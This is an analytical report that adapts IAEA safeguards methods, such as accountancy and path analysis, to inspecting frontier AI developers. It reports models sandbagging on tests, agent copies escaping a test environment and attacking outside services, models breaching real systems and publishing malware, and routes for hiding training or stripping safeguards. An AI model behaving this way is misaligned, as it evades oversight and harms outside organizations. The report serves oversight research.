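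### The dispute of 2012 to 2014

The state-level concept also caused a political fight inside the IAEA. According to Mayhew, the dispute came into the open in 2012, when some member states objected to the concept and to how the agency's staff had communicated about it. Staff had used the term since 2004 and had already written individual plans for dozens of states. That September, the General Conference asked for a report on how the concept had developed.

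Russia was the most prominent critic of state-level evaluation. Under the fixed Safeguards Criteria, a government could roughly predict how much inspection its plants would receive and compare this with its neighbours. Russia and others argued that the new approach gave the agency's staff too much discretion. They also feared that if staff considered all the information about a state, rival governments could influence inspections by passing on intelligence. And if inspections were tailored to each state, two states with similar plants might be inspected differently. An AI developer could raise much the same objections to an inspection plan tailored to one company.

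The Director General delivered the report in August 2013. At the board's September meetings, several governments questioned different parts of it and asked for more detail. The board "took note" of the report, which stops short of approving it, and the Director General promised a second document. The agency invited written comments in November and held six technical meetings with member states between January and July 2014. In August 2014, it issued a supplementary document of about 60 pages, which is the source of several figures cited above.

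| Objection | The IAEA's answer in 2014 | What the answer left open |
|---|---|---|
| Staff have too much discretion | Staff will follow uniform procedures and structured technical methods, without judging a state's intentions | Staff still judge what a state can do and how long it would take |
| Intelligence could steer inspections | Staff check the quality of every piece of information and ask the state about inconsistencies | A false allegation may still cost a state time and attention before staff reject it |
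| States will receive unequal treatment | States with the same type of agreement have the same generic objectives and go through the same process | The same process can produce different amounts of inspection |
| The agency is giving itself new powers | The concept adds no rights or obligations for anyone | The agency may use its existing powers more often in one state than in another |

The agency also promised to keep material accountancy at the centre of its work, consult each state while preparing its plan, and keep the board informed. It said it wanted to improve inspection within each state, not to shift effort from one group of states to another. This assurance was important to governments that expected such a shift to bring them more inspection. It also limited how far the agency could act on its own analysis, since an efficient inspectorate might well want to move staff from states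 with few plausible paths to states with many.

Whether the agency treats states equally depends on what equality means. Under the Criteria, it meant similar checks at similar facilities. Under the state-level concept, it means that the agency applies the same method to every state of the same type, even if the resulting inspections differ. The second meaning is reasonable, but it is much harder to check from outside because a government must be able to see how the agency applied the method.

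The agency kept the concept and extended it to many more states, and the number of plans grew to 130 by 2018. In a 2024 resolution, the General Conference welcomed the clarifications made ten years earlier. The critics did not stop the change, but they got a detailed written account of it and commitments they could hold the agency to.

### Criticisms that remained

Mayhew found in 2020 that the state-level concept was still debated, with some critics challenging the IAEA's objectivity. Critics also continued to complain about secrecy, because even the state concerned cannot read its whole plan.

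The secrecy is reasonable, because a plan shows which steps the agency expects to detect and which it considers difficult, and this would be very useful to a government that wanted to cheat. But secrecy also prevents an honest government from correcting a mistake about its own industry, such as an estimate that it could build an enrichment plant in two years when it has none of the necessary engineers. Even the agency's full yearly report on safeguards is officially available only to member states, although it has often leaked.

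Critics also objected to how much depended on each evaluation group's judgement. The project behind Pathfinder, which began in 2019, was meant to reduce this problem. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia, and from the European Commission helped the IAEA define a model hidden plant, with standard times for processing one significant quantity of material and a list of the equipment and skills a state would need. The groups now sort paths by whether they would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer, and give more attention to the shorter ones. The IAEA describes the results as consistent and reproducible.

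The agency was also more open about this change than about the first one. It explained the new procedure to 25 of its 35 board members and to other interested governments, and asked for their views. But by mid-2025 it had applied the procedure only to states with the broader conclusion and was still adapting it for the rest. The 45 therefore did not yet include states with unanswered questions about undeclared activities, where an error of judgement could matter most.

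No one outside the agency had independently assessed how effective the plans were. Auditors from outside the safeguards department periodically examine its procedures, and the department evaluates whether its own inspections met their objectives, but neither process tests whether a plan would catch a determined violator. An outside reviewer could run a limited test without exposing a real state's plan by giving several evaluation groups the same file on an invented state, with signs of a hidden plant scattered through it. The reviewer would then record how many groups found the plant and what inspections they proposed.

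## What could be counted at an AI developer in place of nuclear material

Nuclear accountancy depends on two conditions. Plutonium and uranium do not vanish, so whatever leaves one place must be somewhere else, and the IAEA has defined how much of each material is significant, such as 8 kg of plutonium. No single thing at a frontier AI developer meets both conditions, but four things might partly substitute for nuclear material.

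| Candidate | What inspectors would count | Can a developer copy or replace it? | Possible significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Devices in data centres | It cannot copy them, but it can rent other chips | No natural figure, because fewer chips can do the same work in more time |
| Training compute | Operations in a training run | Better algorithms can replace it | Enough operations to train a dangerous model, a number that falls every year |
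| Model weights | Copies of a file | It can copy them at almost no cost | One copy of a dangerous model |
| Measured capability | Results on tests | It can reach the same ability by different training | The level at which a model gives substantial help with severe harm |

Baker and colleagues compared the resources used in AI by how specialized they are and how much physical space they take up. Computing hardware did best on the two measures combined. Datasets and algorithms take up little space, skilled researchers can do other work, and electricity has many other uses.

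### Chips

Chips are the closest of the four to nuclear material. They are physical objects that few companies can make, and an inspector can count them. But the count measures only how fast a developer can compute. Baker and colleagues decline to set an exact number of chips for "large-scale" computing, because a slightly smaller cluster can usually run the same job in slightly more time. A very low limit would also cover consumer products, since 100 high-end gaming cards have about the computing power of 33 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips.

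The chips a developer owns may also be a poor guide to the chips it uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the two because some developers rent most of their capacity from cloud companies, while others receive a share of a parent company's. There is plenty of capacity to rent, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's total AI computing power in May 2026 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. An inspector could therefore count every chip at a developer's own sites without learning how much computing the developer can obtain.

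### Matching operations to declared jobs

In compute accounting, inspectors estimate how many operations a cluster performed and compare the total with the jobs that the developer declared. The estimate is

operations = chips × hours × peak operations per chip-hour × utilization.

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and utilization is the share of the chip's theoretical peak that a job achieves. Utilization is difficult to estimate because, according to Baker and colleagues, it can be anywhere from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, hardware and software. They say about 50% is common in training.

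The following cluster is an illustration. It has 10,000 H100s and runs for 100 days, which gives 24 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues use a peak rate of 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for this chip, or 7.13 × 10<sup>18</sup> an hour. At 50% utilization, the total is

24,000,000 × 7.13 × 10<sup>18</sup> × 0.5 ≈ 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

The developer declares that it used the cluster to train Model A, the hypothetical model introduced earlier, and to answer customers' requests. Model A has 500 billion weights and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so training Model A took about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Inspectors could check this by rerunning samples of the training.

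| Use of the cluster | Operations | Chip-hours at 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Training Model A | 6.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 16.8 million |
| Answering customers' requests | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.2 million |
| Unexplained | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.0 million |
| Total | 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 24.0 million |

The unexplained operations would be enough for a second large training run, but they may have an innocent explanation. A company may use its chips less efficiently so that it can answer customers quickly. If that work ran at 29% utilization instead of 50%, it would account for the whole gap. As with unaccounted-for plutonium, the inspector cannot determine the cause from the gap alone.

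Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume high utilization, so that a developer cannot hide work by running its chips more efficiently than expected. But an honest developer with inefficient software could not then account for all its chip-hours. Inspectors could help it become more efficient, but between rival states this would mean handing over technology.

Small jobs are much harder to find. Suppose the undeclared training of Model A on biological data takes 1% of Model A's original training compute, or 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A thousand H100s could do this in a week. It is 0.7% of the cluster's total, which is less than the 1–2% by which Meta found its training speed for Llama 3 varied with the time of day. If the inspectors' estimate of the total has a standard error of 5%, the smallest job they can reliably detect, by the formula for plutonium plants, is 3.29 × 5%,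 or about 16% of the total. That is 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, more than twenty times the size of the biological run.

When the IAEA finds a discrepancy at a nuclear plant, it can have the whole inventory measured again, though this is slow and expensive. Inspectors at an AI developer could not recount chip-hours this way, because a chip-hour leaves nothing behind to measure, so they need trustworthy records made at the time. Some developers have begun to disclose how they use their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of the company's compute allocation and announces a plan to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

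### Copies of the weights

An AI developer's most dangerous possession may be a file of model weights. At two bytes per weight, Model A would fill one terabyte, so a two-terabyte drive, which Baker and colleagues priced at $90, would hold two copies. Stealing plutonium leaves less in the store, but a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place. Inventories taken before and after the theft would then show nothing missing.

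Inspectors could recognize an exact copy by its cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, so the biological version of Model A would not match any hash on the inspectors' list.

The significant quantity of a dangerous model is one copy, because its holder can make as many more as they like. This leaves no room for the measurement error that nuclear inspectors tolerate. Each running copy needs chips, however, so the number of chips someone has still limits how widely they can use the model. Running thousands of copies at once for a cyberattack would need a large cluster, while helping one person with a weapon might need only a few chips.

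### Why a fixed compute threshold loses its meaning

Inspectors could examine only training runs above a set number of operations. The European Union has used a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and an American executive order that President Trump later revoked used 10<sup>26</sup>. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that such rules assume more compute in pretraining produces more capable models. Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The assumption held reliably for several years, but Caputo warned in January 2025 that developers were finding other ways to improve models.

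Better algorithms weaken a threshold even if nothing else changes. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a certain ability takes C<sub>0</sub> operations today, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C<sub>0</sub> ÷ 6<sup>t</sup>.

At a sixfold annual reduction, an ability that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> after one year and 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> after two. The 10,000-chip cluster would need 117 days for the original run, 19 days for its equivalent a year later and about three days after two years. This is like a significant quantity of plutonium shrinking from 8 kg to 1.3 kg in one year and to 220 g in two. The sixfold figure is an estimate, and progress may be slower for some abilities. Even at a threefold rate, the same ability would take only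 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations after two years.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the higher threshold. Anthropic's largest models may have used more. The models below the threshold included some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The operation count covers the later stages of training as well as pretraining, as backslashN noted on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). The same comment called the disclosure bad news for proposed agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, because unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough for such training.

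*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a regulatory threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs of training compute could miss capable models. He said such a threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers. It believes that it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, but it does not know their figures, which they generally keep secret.

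If the rate of improvement is sixfold a year, cutting the threshold tenfold makes up for only about 15 months of progress. Baker noted in 2023 that a threshold would need regular updates to keep covering risky training. But every cut also brings in more harmless projects and smaller companies. A regulator cannot decide how far to cut from compute figures alone and also needs some measure of what the models can do.

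### Perplexity

One proposed measure comes from pretraining itself. Before each token of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p<sub>i</sub> is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its average error over N tokens, called the pretraining loss, is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>),

and its perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one quarter every time has a perplexity of 4. A lower figure means better prediction.

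In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. He proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it improves when algorithms improve. OpenAI published results for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

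Kaplan answered in December with three objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. This stage can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal index of general capability, as reported by Radar Digital and by 凤凰网科技 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

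| Models compared | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost equal | 127 and 142.5 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Almost equal | 130, 133 and 140 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower (better) for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The scores come from tests with different set-ups, so small gaps mean little, but a gap of 12 points or more is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's graph supports Kaplan here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart.

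Kaplan also objects that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and so stay within a limit while giving up almost nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so one Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, yet the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot this trick, but to catch subtler ones they would need to read the developer's training code and data.

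The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that capability rose about half as fast among open-weight models with equal perplexity as it did among the leading open-weight models, with a range of 35% to 75%. If this held for all developers, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that this pattern would hold once companies had no other way to improve their models.

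Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a first step, and they think a third party could easily build a shared test text. But the developer would have no new perplexity figure to give an inspector for the biological version of Model A, because that version began as a copy of a finished model and involved no new pretraining. There is also no particular perplexity at which a model becomes dangerous.

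### Capability tests

The most direct approach is to test for the dangerous ability itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an assessment in which novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. In a hypothetical result where 10% succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it, the model raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. Some developers also state in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon.

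Such a statement is the nearest equivalent to a significant quantity, but capability cannot be summed the way two thefts of 4 kg of plutonium add up to 8 kg. Two models that each fall halfway short of the dangerous level do not add up to a dangerous one, so inspectors could not keep a running total of capability across a company. They would have to test every model, including those they had not been told about.

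Tests also become less useful as models approach the highest possible score. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. Index scores like those in the table above reduce this problem. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain how one such index places models and tests on a single scale of difficulty, so that testers can add harder tests as models master the old ones.

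A more serious limitation is that a test result is a lower bound. If a model completes a task, it can do the task, provided the answers were not in its training data. If it fails, the testers may have used poor instructions, given it too little time or the wrong tools, or run into a refusal that further training would remove. What they measure is

measured capability = best result among the methods tried ≤ actual capability.

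Suppose testers get a model to succeed at a task 20% of the time after a week of work. A year later, users with better tools and many more attempts reach 60% with the same model. The testers' result was a correct lower bound on the model's ability, but a company that treated it as the limit would have badly underestimated the model.

A model that recognizes a test can widen this gap by deliberately doing worse. The result is still a valid lower bound, because a success proves the ability, but it may be far below what the model can do. Repeating the test would not help much, since the model could recognize every version and score consistently low, which would look like a reliable measurement. By contrast, weighing a plutonium sample does not change its mass. Testers could partly calibrate their methods on models trained to hide a known ability, but methods that work on those models might fail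 on one that hides abilities in some other way.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has warned that capability evaluations are not on track to fill their role in governance plans. A whole-organization assessor can use a positive test to prove that a developer has reached a dangerous capability, but a negative test is much weaker evidence that it has not.

### Whether path analysis needs something to count

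A critic could conclude that the nuclear model does not apply to AI at all, because none of the four candidates can be accounted for the way plutonium can. On this view, safeguards work because inspectors can check the material present against the records, and without that check an assessor has only a list of concerns.

The history of safeguards helps with part of this problem. The IAEA began to look at whole states because accountancy had missed Iraq's hidden programme, and it uses path analysis to plan its search for activities missing from the accounts. The 2014 arms control exercise is also encouraging, because its participants found a step worth watching on every route without an agreed equivalent of the 8 kg threshold for plutonium.

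But the IAEA never gave up accountancy, and in 2014 it promised to keep it at the centre of its work. Path analysis depends on the accounts to establish what material a state could start from. It also depends on the significant quantity to define where a path ends, which analysts must know to estimate how long the path takes. The old accounts remain useful even when inspections fail, because the IAEA can still state how much of Iran's enriched uranium it can no longer verify (440.9 kg). An assessor whom an AI developer had shut out for 17 months could not give a comparable figure for copies of a model.

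An assessor could therefore list the steps towards a dangerous capability and choose checks for them without a conserved quantity, contrary to what the critic claims. But the critic is right that an assessor would need one, or something close to it, to conclude that nothing is missing. Compute accounting might come close for large training runs in known clusters. It can't account for small runs and copied weights in this way, so the assessor would have to look for signs of the activity itself, as nuclear inspectors do when they search for a hidden plant.

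## The routes by which a developer could produce or release a dangerous capability

An assessor who cannot account for every copy of a model needs a list of activities to look for. The IAEA derives its list from acquisition paths, which start with what a state already has and end with material for a weapon. The paths for a frontier AI developer could start with its models, chips and staff, and end with a dangerous capability in use.

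The map below needs both production and release routes, because a developer may create a dangerous capability lawfully, and the harm then depends on who can use it. A production route ends when a system under the developer's control has the capability, even if no one has noticed. A release route ends when someone can use the capability for real work or real harm, or when the model acts on outside systems without permission.

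Developers already do part of an acquisition path analysis. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, most of which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind chooses its thresholds by studying the "main foreseeable paths through which a model could result in severe harm". These paths start from an existing model, so they do not cover how a company might come to have a model that its safety team has never tested.

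The map is an original illustration, and no agency or company uses it. It describes the invented developer of Model A, which starts with:

- Model A's weights, a file of one terabyte;
- 10,000 H100 chips and a contract to rent more;
- training data, software and several hundred researchers;
- an affiliate abroad, a contractor that tests models, and a few partners that receive models early.

### Six ways to produce the capability

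In the tables, "published" times come from documented cases or studies, "calculated" times follow from the invented figures in the previous section or from simple arithmetic, and "assumed" times are guesses.

| Production route | Steps | Main assets | Rough time | Would a check on declared models see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New large training run | Collect data; train for months; train further with rewards | 10,000 chips, data, expert staff | About 4 months (calculated) | Yes, once the developer declares the model |
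| Further training of an existing model | Copy the weights; choose data; train | Model A, specialist data, up to 1,000 chips | Minutes to remove safeguards (published); a week to add an ability (calculated) | Only if the developer declares the new version |
| Learning from another model's outputs | Collect answers from a stronger model; train on them | Access to the stronger model, up to 1,000 chips | Weeks (assumed) | Only if the developer declares the new model |
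| Building on open weights | Download a model; train it further or add tools | A few chips, or up to 1,000 | As for further training | Probably not, because the developer did not make the original |
| Rented or affiliated compute | Obtain chips elsewhere; move data and weights; train | Money, and a cloud account or a willing affiliate | Days to set up (assumed), plus the job itself | No, because testing a model does not show where else the developer trains |
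| Tools and cooperating agents | Connect a finished model to tools; run many copies together | Model A, software, chips to run the copies | Hours or days (assumed) | Only in part, because testers may examine one copy without the tools |

A large new training run is the easiest route to detect, but a check may still come late. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the highest cybersecurity threshold in its safety policy. OpenAI made that judgment on 7 August, before releasing Astra. It also reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI disclosed this voluntarily, so the case provides no evidence about concealment, but it does show that a company can have reason to suspect a dangerous capability while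 outsiders can test only its older models.

Further training is much faster. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards in minutes. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, and Gomes notes that the most dangerous changes use too little computing to qualify. This evidence is about exposing abilities a model already has, and adding a new one usually takes more work. The biological version of Model A, for example, was calculated to need a thousand chips for a week.

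A model can also learn from another model's answers, a method called distillation. The new model need not share any weights with the original, so a list of file fingerprints would not connect the two. The original could be a rival's public model or the developer's own unreleased one. Gomes lists distillation among five main threats, and a 2026 report on automated AI research from the American think tank IFP recommends that US agencies and Congress help companies counter it. Both show concern but neither measures the threat, and the evidence for this route is thinner than for the others. Distillation tends to spread an ability that already exists, so it matters most when a developer has a strong model under tight control and a weaker one that many people can use.

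A developer can skip the large training run by starting from open weights. According to Gomes, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and people could run compact versions of some on consumer hardware. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model despite export restrictions on chips, and claimed that it rivalled leading closed models. A developer that declared every model it had trained could still leave out one that its staff had downloaded and modified.

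A developer could get the chips for the other production routes by renting compute or using an affiliate's. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting a training run among several providers with splitting bank payments to stay below a reporting limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that a large job could run across several small data centres, none of which would look suspicious on its own.

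Chips can also leave the known supply. Gomes recounts that the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, enough for a single buyer to build what Baker and colleagues call a large-scale cluster. The smugglers were evading export controls, not hiding a developer's training run, and the authorities caught them. Still, the case is evidence that thousands of chips can move with false paperwork for months.

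The last production route needs no training, because a developer can run many copies of an existing model together, with tools and more time. In July 2026, by IFP's account, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of an internal test environment, take over an OpenAI computing cluster and attack outside services, including Hugging Face. Nobody has shown that one copy would have failed, so the incident does not measure how much cooperation added. IFP also describes an open-ended safety research project lasting five to seven days, in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement and two human researchers achieved 23%. A test in which one copy of Model A answers questions for an hour would be weak evidence of what a hundred copies could do with a week and a set of tools.

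### Six ways to release it

| Release route | Steps | Main assets | Rough time | Would a check on declared models see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public access | Approve the model; connect it to a public service | A finished model, chips to serve customers | Days (assumed) | Yes, if customers use the version that testers saw |
| Publication of weights | Approve the model; upload the file | One copy of the weights | About 2 hours for one terabyte (calculated) | Yes, if testers see that version before the upload |
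| Partner access | Choose partners; give them a version of the model | A finished model, a contract | Days (assumed) | Only if the developer declares the partners' version |
| Internal deployment | Give staff or automated systems access | A model, chips to run it | Hours (assumed) | Often not, because use can begin before any declaration |
| Theft or leak | Someone reaches the weights, copies them and runs them elsewhere | Access, storage, chips to run the copy | Unknown for weights; under 12 hours for business systems in one case (published) | No |
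| Model acting outside its intended environment | The developer gives the model tools; a barrier is missing or fails; the model reaches outside systems | A capable model, a flawed test environment | Under 3 hours in one case (published) | No |

Checks on declared models work best for public access and published weights, because the developer chooses when to release the model and can let testers in first. They work less well if customers can change the model afterwards. In an experiment that Gomes describes, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to remove the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, for less than $0.20. Published weights also can't be recalled, because anyone who downloads them can keep them indefinitely. Model A's file would take a little over two hours to upload at one gigabit a second.

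The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic release some models first to selected partners. This can be a sensible precaution, since a small group may find problems before the public does. But if partners receive a version with fewer safeguards, tests of the public version will not show what partners can do with theirs.

Internal deployment can begin as soon as a model is usable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work on one problem for a long time. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It then added safeguards and replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions,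 and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to enter other employees' computers.

This case is strong evidence for examining internal use directly. A developer could have declared the model and every test result and still missed these failures, because they appeared only when people gave the model long tasks on real company systems. IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between the models companies use internally and those they sell, which would make outside tests of public models less and less revealing.

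The best recent example of theft is only a partial one. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how AI agents belonging to Cathedral, a security company, entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) lists what they reached, including meeting notes, pay details and internal messages. Anthropic said the agents did not reach its model weights, source code or customers' conversations, and that it had noticed some of the activity itself and shut off the access the same day. The 12 hours therefore refers to entering an office network, and the weights may be much harder to reach. But even if the agents had stolen the weights, an inventory of Anthropic's models would not have revealed the theft.

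Models acting outside their intended environments produced the most cases in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, models had entered the real systems of three organizations. The models were told they had no internet access, but an error in a contractor's test environment gave them access. In the worst incident, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

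The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not find any of them until late July. The two affected organizations it could reach had not noticed anything either. Six runs in 141,006 is about 0.004%, so a tester who sampled a few hundred runs would almost certainly have missed all six.

Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had good reason to think they were in a simulation. A follow-up in September weakened this explanation. Anthropic edited the record of one incident to give stronger hints that the systems were real, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. The company also noted that each incident involved a single copy that kept to its assigned exercise and never tried to hide its actions.

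The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) were milder. Claude worked around access restrictions, ran commands on a server and submitted a form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that a small Claude model sent a message telling a police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic judged the effects minimal.

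In a further incident on 20 September, an OpenAI model in training that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web instead reached a public chatbot on the live internet. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its "safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools.

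Nobody at these companies seems to have chosen this route. The IAEA's analysts leave a state's intentions out of their paths, but they still assume that someone in the government would have to decide to build a secret plant. A developer can complete some of the routes in this section by accident. The threat of being caught does little to prevent accidents, so the Jülich researchers' deterrence calculations for states would not apply to those routes.

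### Two routes as technical objectives

The IAEA's three generic objectives have rough equivalents for a developer:

- to detect the misuse or removal of a declared model;
- to detect undeclared work on declared chips;
- to detect undeclared models or computing anywhere else the developer can act.

An assessor can use these to turn a route into technical objectives, as the IAEA did for its conversion-plant example. The production route below is the invented case of a team training a copy of Model A on biological data.

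| Step | Technical objective | General objective it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Copy Model A's weights | Detect a copy going to an unapproved place | Misuse or removal of a declared model |
| Collect specialist biological data | Detect data collection that fits no declared project | Undeclared activity elsewhere |
| Rent 1,000 chips for a week | Detect computing that the developer has not declared | Undeclared activity elsewhere |
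| Train the new version | Detect an undeclared training run | Undeclared activity elsewhere, or undeclared work on declared chips if the team stays in its own cluster |
| Use the new version for research | Detect an undeclared model in use | Undeclared activity elsewhere |

The team can choose among many cloud companies and data suppliers, but it has to start with a copy of Model A, and the assessor knows where the developer keeps its copies. In that respect, the copying step resembles the declared reactor in the IAEA's example. Unlike loading a reactor with secret targets, though, copying a model is routine. The developer's staff copy the weights whenever they start the model on another group of chips, so the objective has to be about where the copy goes. If the team already has a copy left over from an approved project, the step is complete before the assessor starts looking.

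Timely detection is harder than in the nuclear case. The IAEA's shortest detection goal is one month, but a monthly audit could take place well after a one-week training run had finished. The assessor would then need to find the resulting model or records of the run.

The release route below is a model acting outside its intended environment. The events of 2026 provide an example for every step.

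| Step | Technical objective | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff start a task that gives the model tools | Detect tasks that the developer's safety monitoring does not cover | Before August, OpenAI did not monitor all training and other runs with tools |
| A barrier is missing or fails | Detect an open connection before the task starts | Anthropic and its contractor overlooked one for about three months |
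| The model reaches an outside system | Detect the contact while the task is running | OpenAI's monitoring flagged the September breach in 15 minutes |
| The task continues | Detect a failure to stop it | The September task ran for another two and a half hours |
| The developer decides whom to tell | Detect an incident that the developer has not reported | Anthropic contacted the affected organizations three days after identifying the July cases |

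In the nuclear models, a state needs months or years to finish a path, so detecting any one step usually leaves time to respond. On this route, OpenAI detected the breach but failed to stop it promptly. An assessor would therefore have to set an objective for the response as well as the detection. All but the last of these steps can happen within a few hours, too quickly for an outside inspector to catch them in person, so most of the objectives would have to apply to the developer's own monitoring, and the assessor would check that it works.

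### Steps that several routes share

The hypothetical developer has six production routes and six release routes, which makes 36 pairs. Some pairs make little sense, and others would have extra steps, such as downloading an open model, training it on rented chips and then adding tools. An assessor could not plan separate checks for each pair, but many routes pass through the same few steps, as in the nuclear case.

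| Shared step | Production routes | Release routes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a training job | New run; further training; learning from outputs; rented compute; usually open weights | None |
| Copying the developer's own weights | Further training; sometimes rented compute | Publication; theft; sometimes partner access |
| Connecting a model to tools or networks | Tools and cooperating agents; sometimes open weights | Model acting outside its environment; usually internal deployment |
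| Giving someone new permission to use a model | None | Public access; publication; partner access; internal deployment |

Each of the twelve routes includes at least one of these four steps, so an assessor who could observe all of them well would have some chance of detecting every route. Training jobs cover the most production routes, and permissions cover the most release routes. Copying weights may deserve higher priority than its place in the table suggests, because a company can withdraw a partner's access or disconnect a tool but cannot recover stolen weights.

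Every route to harm also requires someone to run the model on chips, just as every route in the 2014 arms control exercise required someone to put a warhead on a missile or aircraft. This shared step is of limited use to an assessor because developers run models as part of their normal business, and after a theft or publication the chips belong to someone else.

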